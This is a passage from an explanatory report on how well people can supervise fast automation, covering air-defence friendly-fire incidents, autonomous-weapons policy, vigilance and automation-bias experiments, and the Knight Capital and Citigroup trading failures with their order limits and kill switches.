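Letting people decide whenever there is time does not always prevent mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system, which links radar, computers and missiles, tracked the airliner correctly and recorded it climbing along a normal commercial route. But members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. The captain, who was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time, took it for an attacking fighter and ordered his crew to fire.

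About seven minutes passed between the airliner's take-off and the launch, far longer than the operators had in the Tornado case but still a short time to identify an aircraft during a gun battle. The software's output was correct. The captain made the decision to fire, so the accident happened under human approval rather than human veto. The crew had expected an attack and interpreted what they saw accordingly.

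In Iraq, the Patriot operators lacked the time and information to correct the system's errors. The Vincennes crew believed an airliner was hostile even though the ship's system had correct data. Switching either weapon to the other form of control would not clearly have prevented the deaths. Automatic firing would not have saved the airliner if the system had acted on the crew's mistaken belief, and a Patriot operator asked to approve the launch might well have done so.

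Hawley and his colleagues went through some 20 years of Patriot's human-factors reports and found no mention of the Vincennes accident, although specialists had discussed it widely, or of Three Mile Island. The people who assessed Patriot still treated it as a manually operated weapon, focusing on things such as controls and displays, while its operators were becoming supervisors.

### From seconds to milliseconds

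Other defensive systems leave people even less time than Patriot does, because they engage threats only at close range. The times below are approximate and apply to a single target.

| System | What it stops | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Iron Dome (Israel) | Rockets | From under 15 seconds for the nearest towns to over a minute for distant ones |
| Aegis (ships) | Aircraft and missiles | Seconds in its fastest engagements |
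| Close-in guns (ships) | Missiles that have got past other defences | About five seconds within the gun's range |
| Counter-rocket systems (bases) | Rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs | Seconds from radar detection |
| Active protection (vehicles) | Anti-tank weapons | Milliseconds |

The figures for Aegis, counter-rocket systems and active protection come from *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a 2026 policy proposal by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. A missile just below the speed of sound travels about 300 metres a second, so it crosses the last 1.5 kilometres, roughly the effective range of a ship's close-in gun, in five seconds. A sailor can put the gun in automatic mode beforehand and may be able to stop it, but can hardly judge each target in that time.

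Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land and ignores those heading for open ground, so the crew has fewer to deal with in the short time available. Active protection systems such as Trophy, by contrast, shoot down an anti-tank weapon just before it reaches the vehicle, which leaves the crew no time to veto a shot. The crew decides only whether to switch the system on, and it then fires within limits its designers have set.

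Ukraine has moved in the same direction against drones, though there the problem is how many Russia can send at once. An operator may have time to consider one slow drone but not all of them. According to *Human vs. Machine*, a 2026 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, Ukraine's Octopus interceptor finds and destroys incoming drones without a person approving each interception. People set the rules of engagement in advance and supervise. The piece argues that requiring approval during a mass attack could lead to more deaths than letting the interceptors act.

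That seems right for unmanned targets, since shooting down a friendly drone by mistake usually destroys only a machine. It becomes doubtful when helicopters or other crewed aircraft fly in the same area. The piece gives no figures on Octopus's mistakes, so its case rests on reasoning about the situation.

When Ukraine attacks, by contrast, people still check the targets and allocate weapons. Its Avengers software identifies up to 12,000 Russian targets a week from drone and camera footage, or about one every 50 seconds. Spending five minutes checking each one would take 1,000 hours a week, the work of 25 people on 40-hour weeks. Ukraine can find that many people, and its officers can leave targets they have no munitions for, an option that people defending a city against drones don't have.

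### What the American directive allows

The US Department of Defense sets out its rules on weapons that choose their own targets in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from November 2012. The directive requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it does not specify how much judgment is appropriate or how long a person should have to exercise it.

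In automatic mode, Patriot is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon under the directive. Such weapons select and engage targets by themselves, but must be designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive permits them for defending bases, vehicles and ships against very fast or very large attacks, and exempts these uses from the senior review that most other autonomous weapons need. It therefore accepts a veto in place of prior approval where approval is hardest, provided the operator can intervene in time. For the fastest threats, that condition is difficult to meet in more than a formal sense.

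Hawley is sceptical of such conditions in practice. Air defence systems had worked for some 20 years under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials could consider it met if somebody was sitting at the console. He argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

A revision may already have replaced the 2023 version of the directive, or may soon do so. The 2023 version was still the latest in March 2026, when the Congressional Research Service described US policy. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't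 Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending and warned that people routinely confuse the directive's categories with one another.

*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a June 2026 Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the military approved in April without announcing it. The revised doctrine foresees a change from people initiating actions to AI initiating them while people monitor, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both could be true, since the doctrine concerns future systems and the official described present ones. The doctrine also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for guidelines, but does not supply them.

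### Would five seconds be enough?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when operations required it, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming projectiles, such as Trophy and counter-rocket guns. It would mainly cover attacks on people, vehicles and ships where a few seconds' delay does no harm.

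Five seconds lies between the lower and upper ends of the estimate. The lower end comes from studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars. Drivers with less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the situation, and their understanding kept improving with more time, up to about seven seconds. The upper end comes from combat research in which position updates that arrived about ten seconds late made it significantly harder to identify friends and enemies.

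The driving studies are a reasonable starting point, though recognising a hazard on a road is easier than deciding whether a radar track is hostile. The combat research is less relevant because it measured the effect of old information, whereas the proposal concerns time to think about current information. It therefore can't show that ten seconds of thinking would be too long.

The proposal also relies on a main example, the Tornado, that doesn't fit. The group gives the time from detection to impact as under ten seconds, while Hawley, who investigated the case, gives that figure for the decision. Either way, a five-second minimum might have changed nothing, as the group partly concedes by presenting the case only as evidence of how quickly human control breaks down. The exception for incoming projectiles is a larger problem. Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile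 and the F-18's false track as a ballistic missile, so both would have fallen under the exception and neither crew would have been entitled to the five seconds. The exception depends on the machine's classification, so the minimum gives no protection when the machine has misidentified the target as a projectile.

Hill and Gerras (2024), both professors at the US Army War College, go further and argue that keeping people in charge of decisions in a fast, AI-driven war will produce at best an illusion of human control. Their essay appeared in the college's online journal, War Room, in a series from September 2024, although the web page now shows a much later date. It was therefore not a reply to the five-second proposal, which came later.

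Hill and Gerras argue that more sensors, more autonomous weapons and closer links between them will increase the number of decisions and shorten the time for each. The people who must approve the decisions will fall behind and look for shortcuts. These people may approve decisions in bundles without knowing what each bundle contains, accept whatever the AI recommends, or change the settings without permission so that the AI handles more cases alone. The machine then effectively makes the decisions, although a person is recorded as making them. Hill and Gerras conclude that weapons that kill without human intervention are probably inevitable, though they do not welcome this.

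Their best evidence is the reported experience of Israeli officers with Lavender, an AI system that selected people in Gaza as bombing targets. One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, four times the proposed five-second minimum, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. A delay can give people time to think, but it can't make them think or give them information to check the recommendation against.

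Hill and Gerras describe reviewers who fail to catch the machine's mistakes. That doesn't show that the reviewers should be removed, because the mistakes would remain. Patriot crews trusted their system too much, and that same system misclassified the aircraft. Hill and Gerras have a stronger case for removing the person when a delay in one decision makes the next ones out of date, as it might with hundreds of coordinated drones, than when each decision is independent.

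Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, take a middle position. They too consider passive monitoring insufficient, but propose requiring human decisions at set points, such as when an operation is about to escalate, and allowing machines more autonomy when time is short. The Cipher Brief piece suggests using fast, supervised machines for mass air defence, requiring real human approval for slower decisions with higher stakes, and treating an approval rate near 100% as a warning sign. Neither proposal gives much guidance on how to tell, within seconds, which kind of decision a radar track calls for, so both fit planned attacks better than missile defence.

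In planned attacks, time is often short because there are too few reviewers. Another officer said 36,000 Lavender targets were still waiting. At 20 seconds each, one person could review them in 200 hours, and a five-second minimum would make no difference. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take 6,000 hours, or 750 eight-hour shifts. An army could assign more officers or strike fewer targets, but the crew that faced the Tornado had neither option.

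## How well people supervise fast automation

Both times Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft in Iraq, people at the console could have stopped the launch. Psychologists have studied people in that position since the Second World War, mostly by having volunteers watch a simulated control panel and then making something go wrong. To use a veto well, a supervisor has to notice a problem, work out what is happening and be willing to overrule the machine, and people have trouble with all three. Most of the experiments used small groups and simplified tasks, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does.

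### Noticing a problem

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes the test he built. Volunteers watched a pointer move in regular steps around a blank white background, like a radar sweep, and had to report its rare double jumps. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour of a two-hour watch and more slowly after that, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter. In later experiments the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

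Lack of effort does not seem to be the main problem. The radar operators were well trained and had every reason to find submarines. Mackworth found that urging volunteers to be especially attentive had no effect, but that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline (recounted in Klein and Feltmate, 2025, *The vigilance decrement*).

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Operators may get worse at telling signals from harmless events, or they may see just as well but become less willing to report doubtful signals. Suppose harmless events average 0 on some brightness scale and real signals average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An operator who reports everything above 1 catches 84% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 16% of the harmless events. An operator who sees equally well but reports only events above 2 catches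 50% of the signals and raises a false alarm on 2% of the harmless events. *Beyond detection rate* points out that studies that record only the detection rate can't distinguish this caution from failing perception.

False alarms also tend to fall during a watch, which suggests that caution explains much of the decline in detections. This caution may be sensible, since volunteers learn during the test how rare the signals are. Klein and Feltmate add that some people may stop looking for a while, which lowers both detections and false alarms.

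People also miss more signals, and take longer to notice the rest, when the harmless events between signals come faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A supervisor of fast automation, who sees a great many routine actions for each bad one, therefore has a harder job than Mackworth's volunteers did.

People's performance doesn't always decline during long monitoring sessions. In experiments by Adams and his colleagues, people monitored up to 36 sources at once for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed many signals throughout. Fisk and Schneider found that volunteers who had practised for several hundred trials, until detection became automatic, performed steadily for the whole session.

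### Machines that rarely fail

People have good reason to pay less attention to reliable automation. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simple simulator, steering and managing fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers were supposed to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about a third of them when the system's reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who had only the gauges to watch did well in both cases, so the missed faults came from having other work to do alongside a machine that seemed to need no checking.

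Drivers behave similarly. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who had tested the company's Autopilot system in 2016. He had become so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while immersed in emails or calls. The American road safety regulator later examined nearly a thousand crashes and found at least 13 fatal ones in which foreseeable misuse by drivers had apparently played a role. These crashes show that telling drivers to stay attentive, as Tesla did, was not enough. They don't show whether Autopilot is more dangerous than unassisted driving, because the count leaves out crashes that the system prevented.

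### Taking back control

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to understand it. Researchers call this understanding situational awareness. Hawley and colleagues cite the engineer Mica Endsley's definition, which covers perceiving what is going on, grasping what it means and projecting what will happen next. Someone running a process by hand already has most of this awareness, but a supervisor may have to build it after the failure, as Knight Capital's staff were trying to do while their system kept trading.

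*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* builds on an experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), who gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. When the program failed, people with less situational awareness took longer to decide. In a follow-up, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, thirty people worked through simulations with different degrees of automation and several failures. While the automation was working, it helped them most by carrying out the actions, but they recovered less well from a failure if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves.

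One compromise is to automate only part of the job so that the person stays involved, but the evidence on this is mixed. In the thirty-person experiment, people and computers did significantly worse when they drew up the options together than when either did so alone.

People differ widely in how quickly they take back control of an automated car. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, put 26 people in a simulator at 70 miles an hour and asked them to resume control when nothing urgent was happening. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, but times ranged from 2 to nearly 26 seconds. Drivers who had been reading took a median of about 6 seconds, with times from 3 to 21. In the earlier experiments they reviewed, where drivers mostly had to react to a hazard, the average was about three seconds.

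At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in the 4.6 seconds the median driver needs to take over, and about 800 metres in the 26 seconds the slowest needs. With eight seconds' warning of a hazard, the median driver would take over in time, but the slowest would do so hundreds of metres too late. The slowest drivers were under no pressure, so they would probably respond faster in an emergency. But drivers can take the wheel before they understand the road, so the three-second average probably understates the time they need. A system designed around the average would give slower drivers too little time.

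### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why better automation can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate whatever they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator must then monitor the machine, a task Mackworth had shown people do badly, and take over in situations it can't handle. Those situations are likely to be unusual, so the operator needs more skill than before. But skill fades without use, and the better the machine works, the less practice the operator gets.

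Suppose a plant has 20 faults a year and its operators handle them all by hand. In ten years an operator sees 200 faults, most of them easy. If a new control system handles 19 of the 20 each year, the operator sees only ten in ten years, all of them faults the system couldn't handle. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise a new system still have the skills they learned doing the work by hand. Their successors won't have those skills, so a system can look safe for years before the problem appears.

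She also saw a difficulty that training can't remove. If a computer makes the decisions because it is faster than a person, or can take more into account, the person cannot check each decision as the computer makes it. A supervisor can at most judge whether the results look acceptable, which works only if bad results become visible before they do serious damage. That is often true in a chemical plant but rarely in missile defence.

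### Disagreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on it under time pressure, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each person learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of the wings and tail, then identified ten aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds a teammate, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered an answer, and the person could switch to it. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

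People who knew least about AI switched to its answer about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% among people with some background and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a sign that a little knowledge of AI makes people too confident in it. But switching was not necessarily a mistake, since much of the advice was right. The volunteers also had little to lose by taking advice, because they were barely better than chance at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in untimed practice, where guessing would give 2.5.

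Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from the original sample who were of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture, the public followed wrong advice about 18% of the time and the cadets about 8%, after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI.

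The researchers think that military and AI training may explain the difference, though they can't show it. The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public. The adjustment should account for some of this gap, but five practice questions are a crude measure of skill. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and AI became much more familiar in that time.

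Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust much more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably too high. The 236 cadets had five easier rounds each, and four of the nine versions of a round included AI advice, so about 236 × 5 × 4/9 = 524 of these rounds should have come with advice. The comparison includes 516 trials, which suggests that the researchers counted nearly all of them, not only those in which the AI's advice differed from the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right at first, received matching advice and kept the same answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

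Of the recent work on people checking AI output, this experiment is among the closest to the job of a Patriot operator, who has about 15 seconds. But it differs in ways that probably made the volunteers look better than real supervisors. They gave their own answer before they heard the machine's, whereas a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification from the start. The survey took the cadets a median of 12 minutes, so their attention had little time to fade. The advice was also often wrong, and a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. The experiment also couldn't measure what happens when a machine misses something and gives no advice, which is the failure that matters most to a person on the loop.

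### When a supervisor improves on the machine

An imperfect supervisor is still better than none, provided that they leave the machine's correct actions alone. Suppose a machine takes 10,000 actions and gets 100 of them wrong. A supervisor who catches a third of the errors, as the volunteers with the steady system did in the 1993 experiment, leaves 67, and one who catches four-fifths leaves 20.

If the supervisor also wrongly stops 1% of the 9,900 correct actions, that adds 99 new errors, which brings the total above the machine's own 100 in both cases. Whether this matters depends on how much harm a wrong stop does. Holding up a correct bank transfer for an hour is usually a nuisance, while calling off a correct shot at a missile may kill people. So a veto is most useful where the machine errs fairly often and stopping it does little harm. As the machine improves, the supervisor has fewer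 errors to catch, and mistaken interventions matter more.

In some jobs, operators already accept that intervening would make things worse. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of F/A-18 pilots, who keep both hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier. They do this because the computer sets the best angle for the climb and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The flight manual tells pilots to monitor the launch closely but to try to stay out of the loop.

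### What helps

Practice on difficult cases has the best support. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people who train with frequent signals later detect more of them than people who train with rare ones, even when the signals become rare. This supports using simulators that produce far more failures than the real system does. Bainbridge recommended both simulator practice and regular periods of manual control. Practice also makes people more willing to trust their own judgement. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people who had got every practice question right switched to the AI's answer 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got them all wrong. Routine drills like those Patriot crews had before 2003 are a poor substitute, because they cover situations the machine already handles well.

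The benefit of telling people about a system's limits is less clear. Cadets switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser, human or AI, had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The public hardly distinguished between the two descriptions. The descriptions were unrelated to the advice's accuracy, so the cadets' response shows that they paid attention but not that they made better decisions. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people check the answer independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

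Showing supervisors fewer routine events should help, because people are much worse at detecting problems when events come quickly. The operators at Milford Haven had far more alarms than they could read. Adding warnings is less certain to help. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made the alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 the regulator opened a new investigation that covered the update.

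Short breaks also help. In an early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock like Mackworth's while also responding to flashes of light. Without breaks, they detected less and reacted more slowly as time went on, but 30 seconds' rest every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. During a break, somebody else has to keep watch or the process has to pause.

Slowing or pausing an automated process gives its supervisor time to rest and to understand the problem. An automated car that slows down while its driver looks up from a book leaves more time before harm occurs, so even a driver who needs 26 seconds may act in time. A trading firm can gain time by stopping its programs if it has decided beforehand what should trigger the stop and who may order it.

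## Order limits and kill switches in trading firms

On the morning of 1 August 2012, one of Knight Capital's programs began buying and selling shares that no customer had ordered. Knight had no written rule on when to disconnect a faulty program from the market, and its staff took about 45 minutes to stop this one. The firm lost more than $460 million. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm. Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings.

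### The eighth server

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in American shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. If a customer wants 500 shares, a router like SMARS might send out five child orders for 100 shares each, and it has to count the shares bought so that it stops at 500.

SMARS contained an old feature, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 programmers moved Power Peg's share counter to an earlier point in the program. Nobody then tested whether Power Peg would still stop once a parent order was filled, and it no longer did.

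In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Knight's programmers intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and they reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order that switches a feature on. "Yes" would start the new feature on a server with the new code, but Power Peg on a server with the old code. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of SMARS's eight servers. Knight did not require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

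On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. In 45 minutes, SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second and nearly 19,000 per customer order.

Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In another 74, it had sold $3.15 billion more than it owned and would have to buy the shares back. In 37 stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. Most of the trades stood, because exchanges cancel a mistaken trade only if its price was far enough from the market price.

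### Why people did not stop it

Knight's staff had a warning 89 minutes before the market opened. SMARS had also received some flagged orders for early trading, and from 8:01 an internal system sent e-mails that named SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". By 9:30 it had sent 97 of them to a group of Knight employees. Its designers had not intended these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. The time to harm would have been long enough for almost any response if somebody had been watching for the e-mails.

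When trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up in the "33 Account", where Knight put trades that its systems could not match to a customer's order. They saw it on PMON, the firm's main risk-monitoring tool, which gave no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. PMON also lagged and showed wrong figures when trading was heavy, as it was that morning. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where the new ones were coming from.

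The account had a limit of $2 million. Knight's unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, and if they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. But no program enforced the limit. Knight knew how to build such a program, since it automatically shut down some strategies in one of its trading groups when their losses became too large.

Knight also had no procedure for such incidents, so its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that had it, which made things worse because those servers then ran Power Peg as well. Reverting a bad update is often sensible, but the previous version had been harmless only because no orders carried the flag, and now they did.

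A rule to disconnect first and investigate afterwards would have been worth having even if it often stopped a healthy system. Suppose disconnecting a healthy router costs $1 million in lost business, and a faulty one costs $10 million for every minute it stays connected, about Knight's average. Spending five minutes looking for a fault then costs $50 million if there is one. If the chance of a fault is p, waiting costs 50p million dollars on average and disconnecting immediately costs 1 − p million, so staff should disconnect if p is above 1/51, or about 2%. They can't be expected to work this out while the positions are growing, so the firm has to do it beforehand.

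### Rule 15c3-5

Knight broke Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The SEC's adopting notice, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), applies the rule to brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. Some requirements took effect in July 2011 and the rest by the end of November, eight months before Knight's failure. WilmerHale's client note, *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, points out that Nasdaq had already brought a case under the rule against another broker, Jefferies, in December 2011.

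The table compares the main clauses of *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, as they stood in 2011, with what the SEC found at Knight.

| Clause | What the broker must do | What Knight had |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (b) Written system | Set up and document controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of trading | A description that was still incomplete in 2012 |
| (c)(1)(i) Capital thresholds | Reject orders that would take a customer or the whole firm past a pre-set limit | Limits for some groups, but no firm-wide limit that could block an order |
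| (c)(1)(ii) Price, size and duplicate checks | Reject orders with an unreasonable price or size, singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates | Checks before orders reached SMARS, but too few inside it |
| (c)(2) Regulatory checks | Keep out unauthorised users and restricted shares, and send trade reports to surveillance staff at once | The SEC alleged no breach of this clause |
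| (d) Control of the checks | Keep the checks under the broker's own control | The SEC alleged no breach of this clause |
| (e)(1) Annual review | Review at least once a year whether the controls work | Reviews that did not consider a fault in SMARS |
| (e)(2) Chief executive's certificate | Certify each year that the controls comply with the rule | A certificate that "processes" were in place to comply |

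The wording of the certificate was a drafting error that the chief executive did not notice, and the SEC accepted that he believed Knight was complying. The reviews behind the certificate were a bigger problem, because staff listed Knight's controls and confirmed that they worked as intended but did not ask what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. When it announced the case, the SEC (2013) said that brokers must ask this about every component.

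Knight had also received a warning of this kind in October 2011, when one of its desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise and sent out wrong quotes on Monday morning. The error cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders too.

The rule lets each firm set its own limits, because a limit that suits a large market maker would be useless for a small broker. This flexibility means a firm can believe it complies even when its limits are not connected to anything that enforces them. Knight's reviewers had concluded in 2011 that its controls satisfied the rule.

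### One order through the checks

Suppose a customer asks a broker to buy 500 shares that trade at $17, and the broker's router splits the order into five child orders of 100 shares. The broker's software runs a series of checks on each child order before sending it. The limits in the table below are invented. The last column shows a router with Knight's fault, which keeps sending 100-share orders after it has bought all 500 shares. Knight's trades also averaged about 100 shares, at a rate of about seven trades a second for each customer order.

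| Check | Limit | Normal child order | Orders from a router with Knight's fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Within 5% of the current price | Passes | All pass |
| Size | 10,000 shares | Passes | All pass |
| Repeats | 50 orders a second in one stock | Passes | All pass |
| Match with the parent order | 500 shares in total | Passes | The sixth fails, in less than a second |
| Firm-wide capital | $1 billion | Passes | All fail after about seven minutes |

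Each faulty order looks ordinary by itself, so it passes the price and size checks. A price check that follows the current price can also miss an error that is moving the price. Knight had a 9.5% cap measured from the price when SMARS received the parent order, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened. The check for repeated orders could catch the fault if the broker set a lower limit, but that might also block busy, legitimate trading.

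The comparison with the parent order works best because it tests for exactly what went wrong and stops only the faulty orders. The capital limit works without guessing the kind of fault, but it acts late. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have taken nearly seven minutes to reach $1 billion. If losses grew in proportion, the firm would have lost about $70 million by then. A limit of $50 million would have acted after 20 seconds and cut the loss to about $3.5 million, but a firm that handles a tenth of American trading might reach it on a normal day. A limit on the 33 Account alone could be much lower, because few trades belonged there.

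A capital check also has to count orders that the firm has sent but the exchange has not yet filled. Knight's position limits counted only completed trades. With such a check, if a thousand orders are still unfilled when the firm's position reaches its limit, all of them have already passed.

Where a trading firm checks its orders matters as much as the limit it sets. Knight's customer interface and order management system had checks, but only 212 ordinary orders passed through them, because the malfunction occurred at a later stage. The SEC therefore faulted Knight for having inadequate controls immediately before orders went to the market.

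The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority describes how Citigroup's London trading arm accidentally disabled a check in the last router before the market. In January 2021 staff asked the technology team to switch off some of the router's checks because another program already performed them. Because of a software bug, this also switched off the check for duplicate child orders, along with the checks on volume and price. In May the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock.

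The exchange noticed the fault at 14:27. By 14:45, when Citigroup's staff cancelled the parent order, the router had sent 1,066,493 child orders. Sending that many at 600 a second takes about 30 minutes, so the fault had probably been running for about 12 minutes before the exchange noticed it. Citigroup's monitoring teams missed it because they relied on notifications from the check that the bug had disabled.

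### Kill switches

A pre-set limit normally rejects new orders, while a kill switch can also cancel orders already waiting at an exchange. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders at every exchange it trades on. The firm must also know which algorithm, trader or client sent each order, so that it can cancel only the faulty ones.

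Firms asked whether this meant a single button for all their systems. ESMA, the EU's markets supervisor, replied in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they could use a mixture of switches and procedures, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all orders at once.

RTS 6 also requires a firm's software to disable a trading system automatically after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated employee switches it back on. A cap of 1,000 trades for each customer order, far more than a small investor's order needs, would have stopped Knight's orders in about two and a half minutes on average. RTS 6 separately requires alerts to reach staff within five seconds of an event. At Knight's rate, about 7,500 trades would have gone through in five seconds, before anybody had read the alert.

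Exchanges have their own kill switches. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), the British copy of the EU regulation for trading venues, requires an exchange to limit how many orders each member sends per second and to be able to suspend a member. The exchange must also be able to cancel a member's unfilled orders when the member asks because it cannot do so itself, when the order book contains erroneous duplicates, and after a suspension.

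An exchange's kill switch does not depend on the firm's broken systems. But the exchange sees only the orders that reach it and does not know what the customer asked for. It would have had little reason to question any one of Knight's 100-share orders, though it could have noticed how many there were.

A firm can't be sure its kill switch works under load unless it has tested it. RTS 6 requires a yearly test with twice the highest number of messages, and twice the highest volume of trades, the firm saw in the previous six months. The firm's controls, including the kill switch, must withstand both. Firms must also write down when staff should use the switch, train them, and test their wider plan for shutting down and restarting every year. In 2018, Citigroup's internal auditors found that weaknesses in its electronic trading could prevent the firm from properly monitoring when a kill switch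 had worked and when business had resumed.

Other parts of RTS 6 are meant to prevent the fault itself. A person chosen by senior management must review every significant change to a live trading system, and new algorithms must start with limits on the number and value of their orders. A proper check of Knight's update would have found that code was missing from the eighth server.

A kill switch can also create a risk, because it cancels orders but not completed trades. Suppose a market maker has bought $200 million of shares from a customer and is selling index futures to protect itself against a market fall. If somebody presses the switch when the firm has sold only $80 million of futures, $120 million of the shares are unprotected, and a 1% fall costs the firm $1.2 million. Knight had the same problem on a larger scale, since disconnecting SMARS left it with $6.65 billion of positions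 to get rid of.

Stopping a firm's trading does not by itself put the firm in a safe state. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to have another way of managing their positions and to be able to shut an algorithm down without disrupting the market. ESMA recommends adequate and gradual procedures. A firm might first block orders that would increase its positions while allowing those that reduce them, and cancel everything only if it can't trust its records of what it holds. This takes more time and judgment than pressing a button, so it works better when the firm can still tell good orders from bad than in a fault like Citigroup's in 2021.

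### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

A Citigroup trader in London made a much larger mistake on 2 May 2022, even though RTS 6 still applied in Britain after it left the EU. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion.

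The trader checked the value on one part of the screen. A price feed was missing, so the software had used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000 there, which looked like the number the trader expected. The trader did not check the other fields, which showed the correct total.

Citigroup had hard blocks, which traders could not override, and soft blocks, which they could. The order-entry system listed both kinds in one window with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader could have cancelled everything but overrode the soft warnings, then clicked "OK" in a last window that showed a total of about $196 billion. The orders reached the trading algorithm at 08:56:40, at most 40 seconds after the warnings appeared at 08:56. Reading all the warnings in that time would have meant reading about 18 a second.

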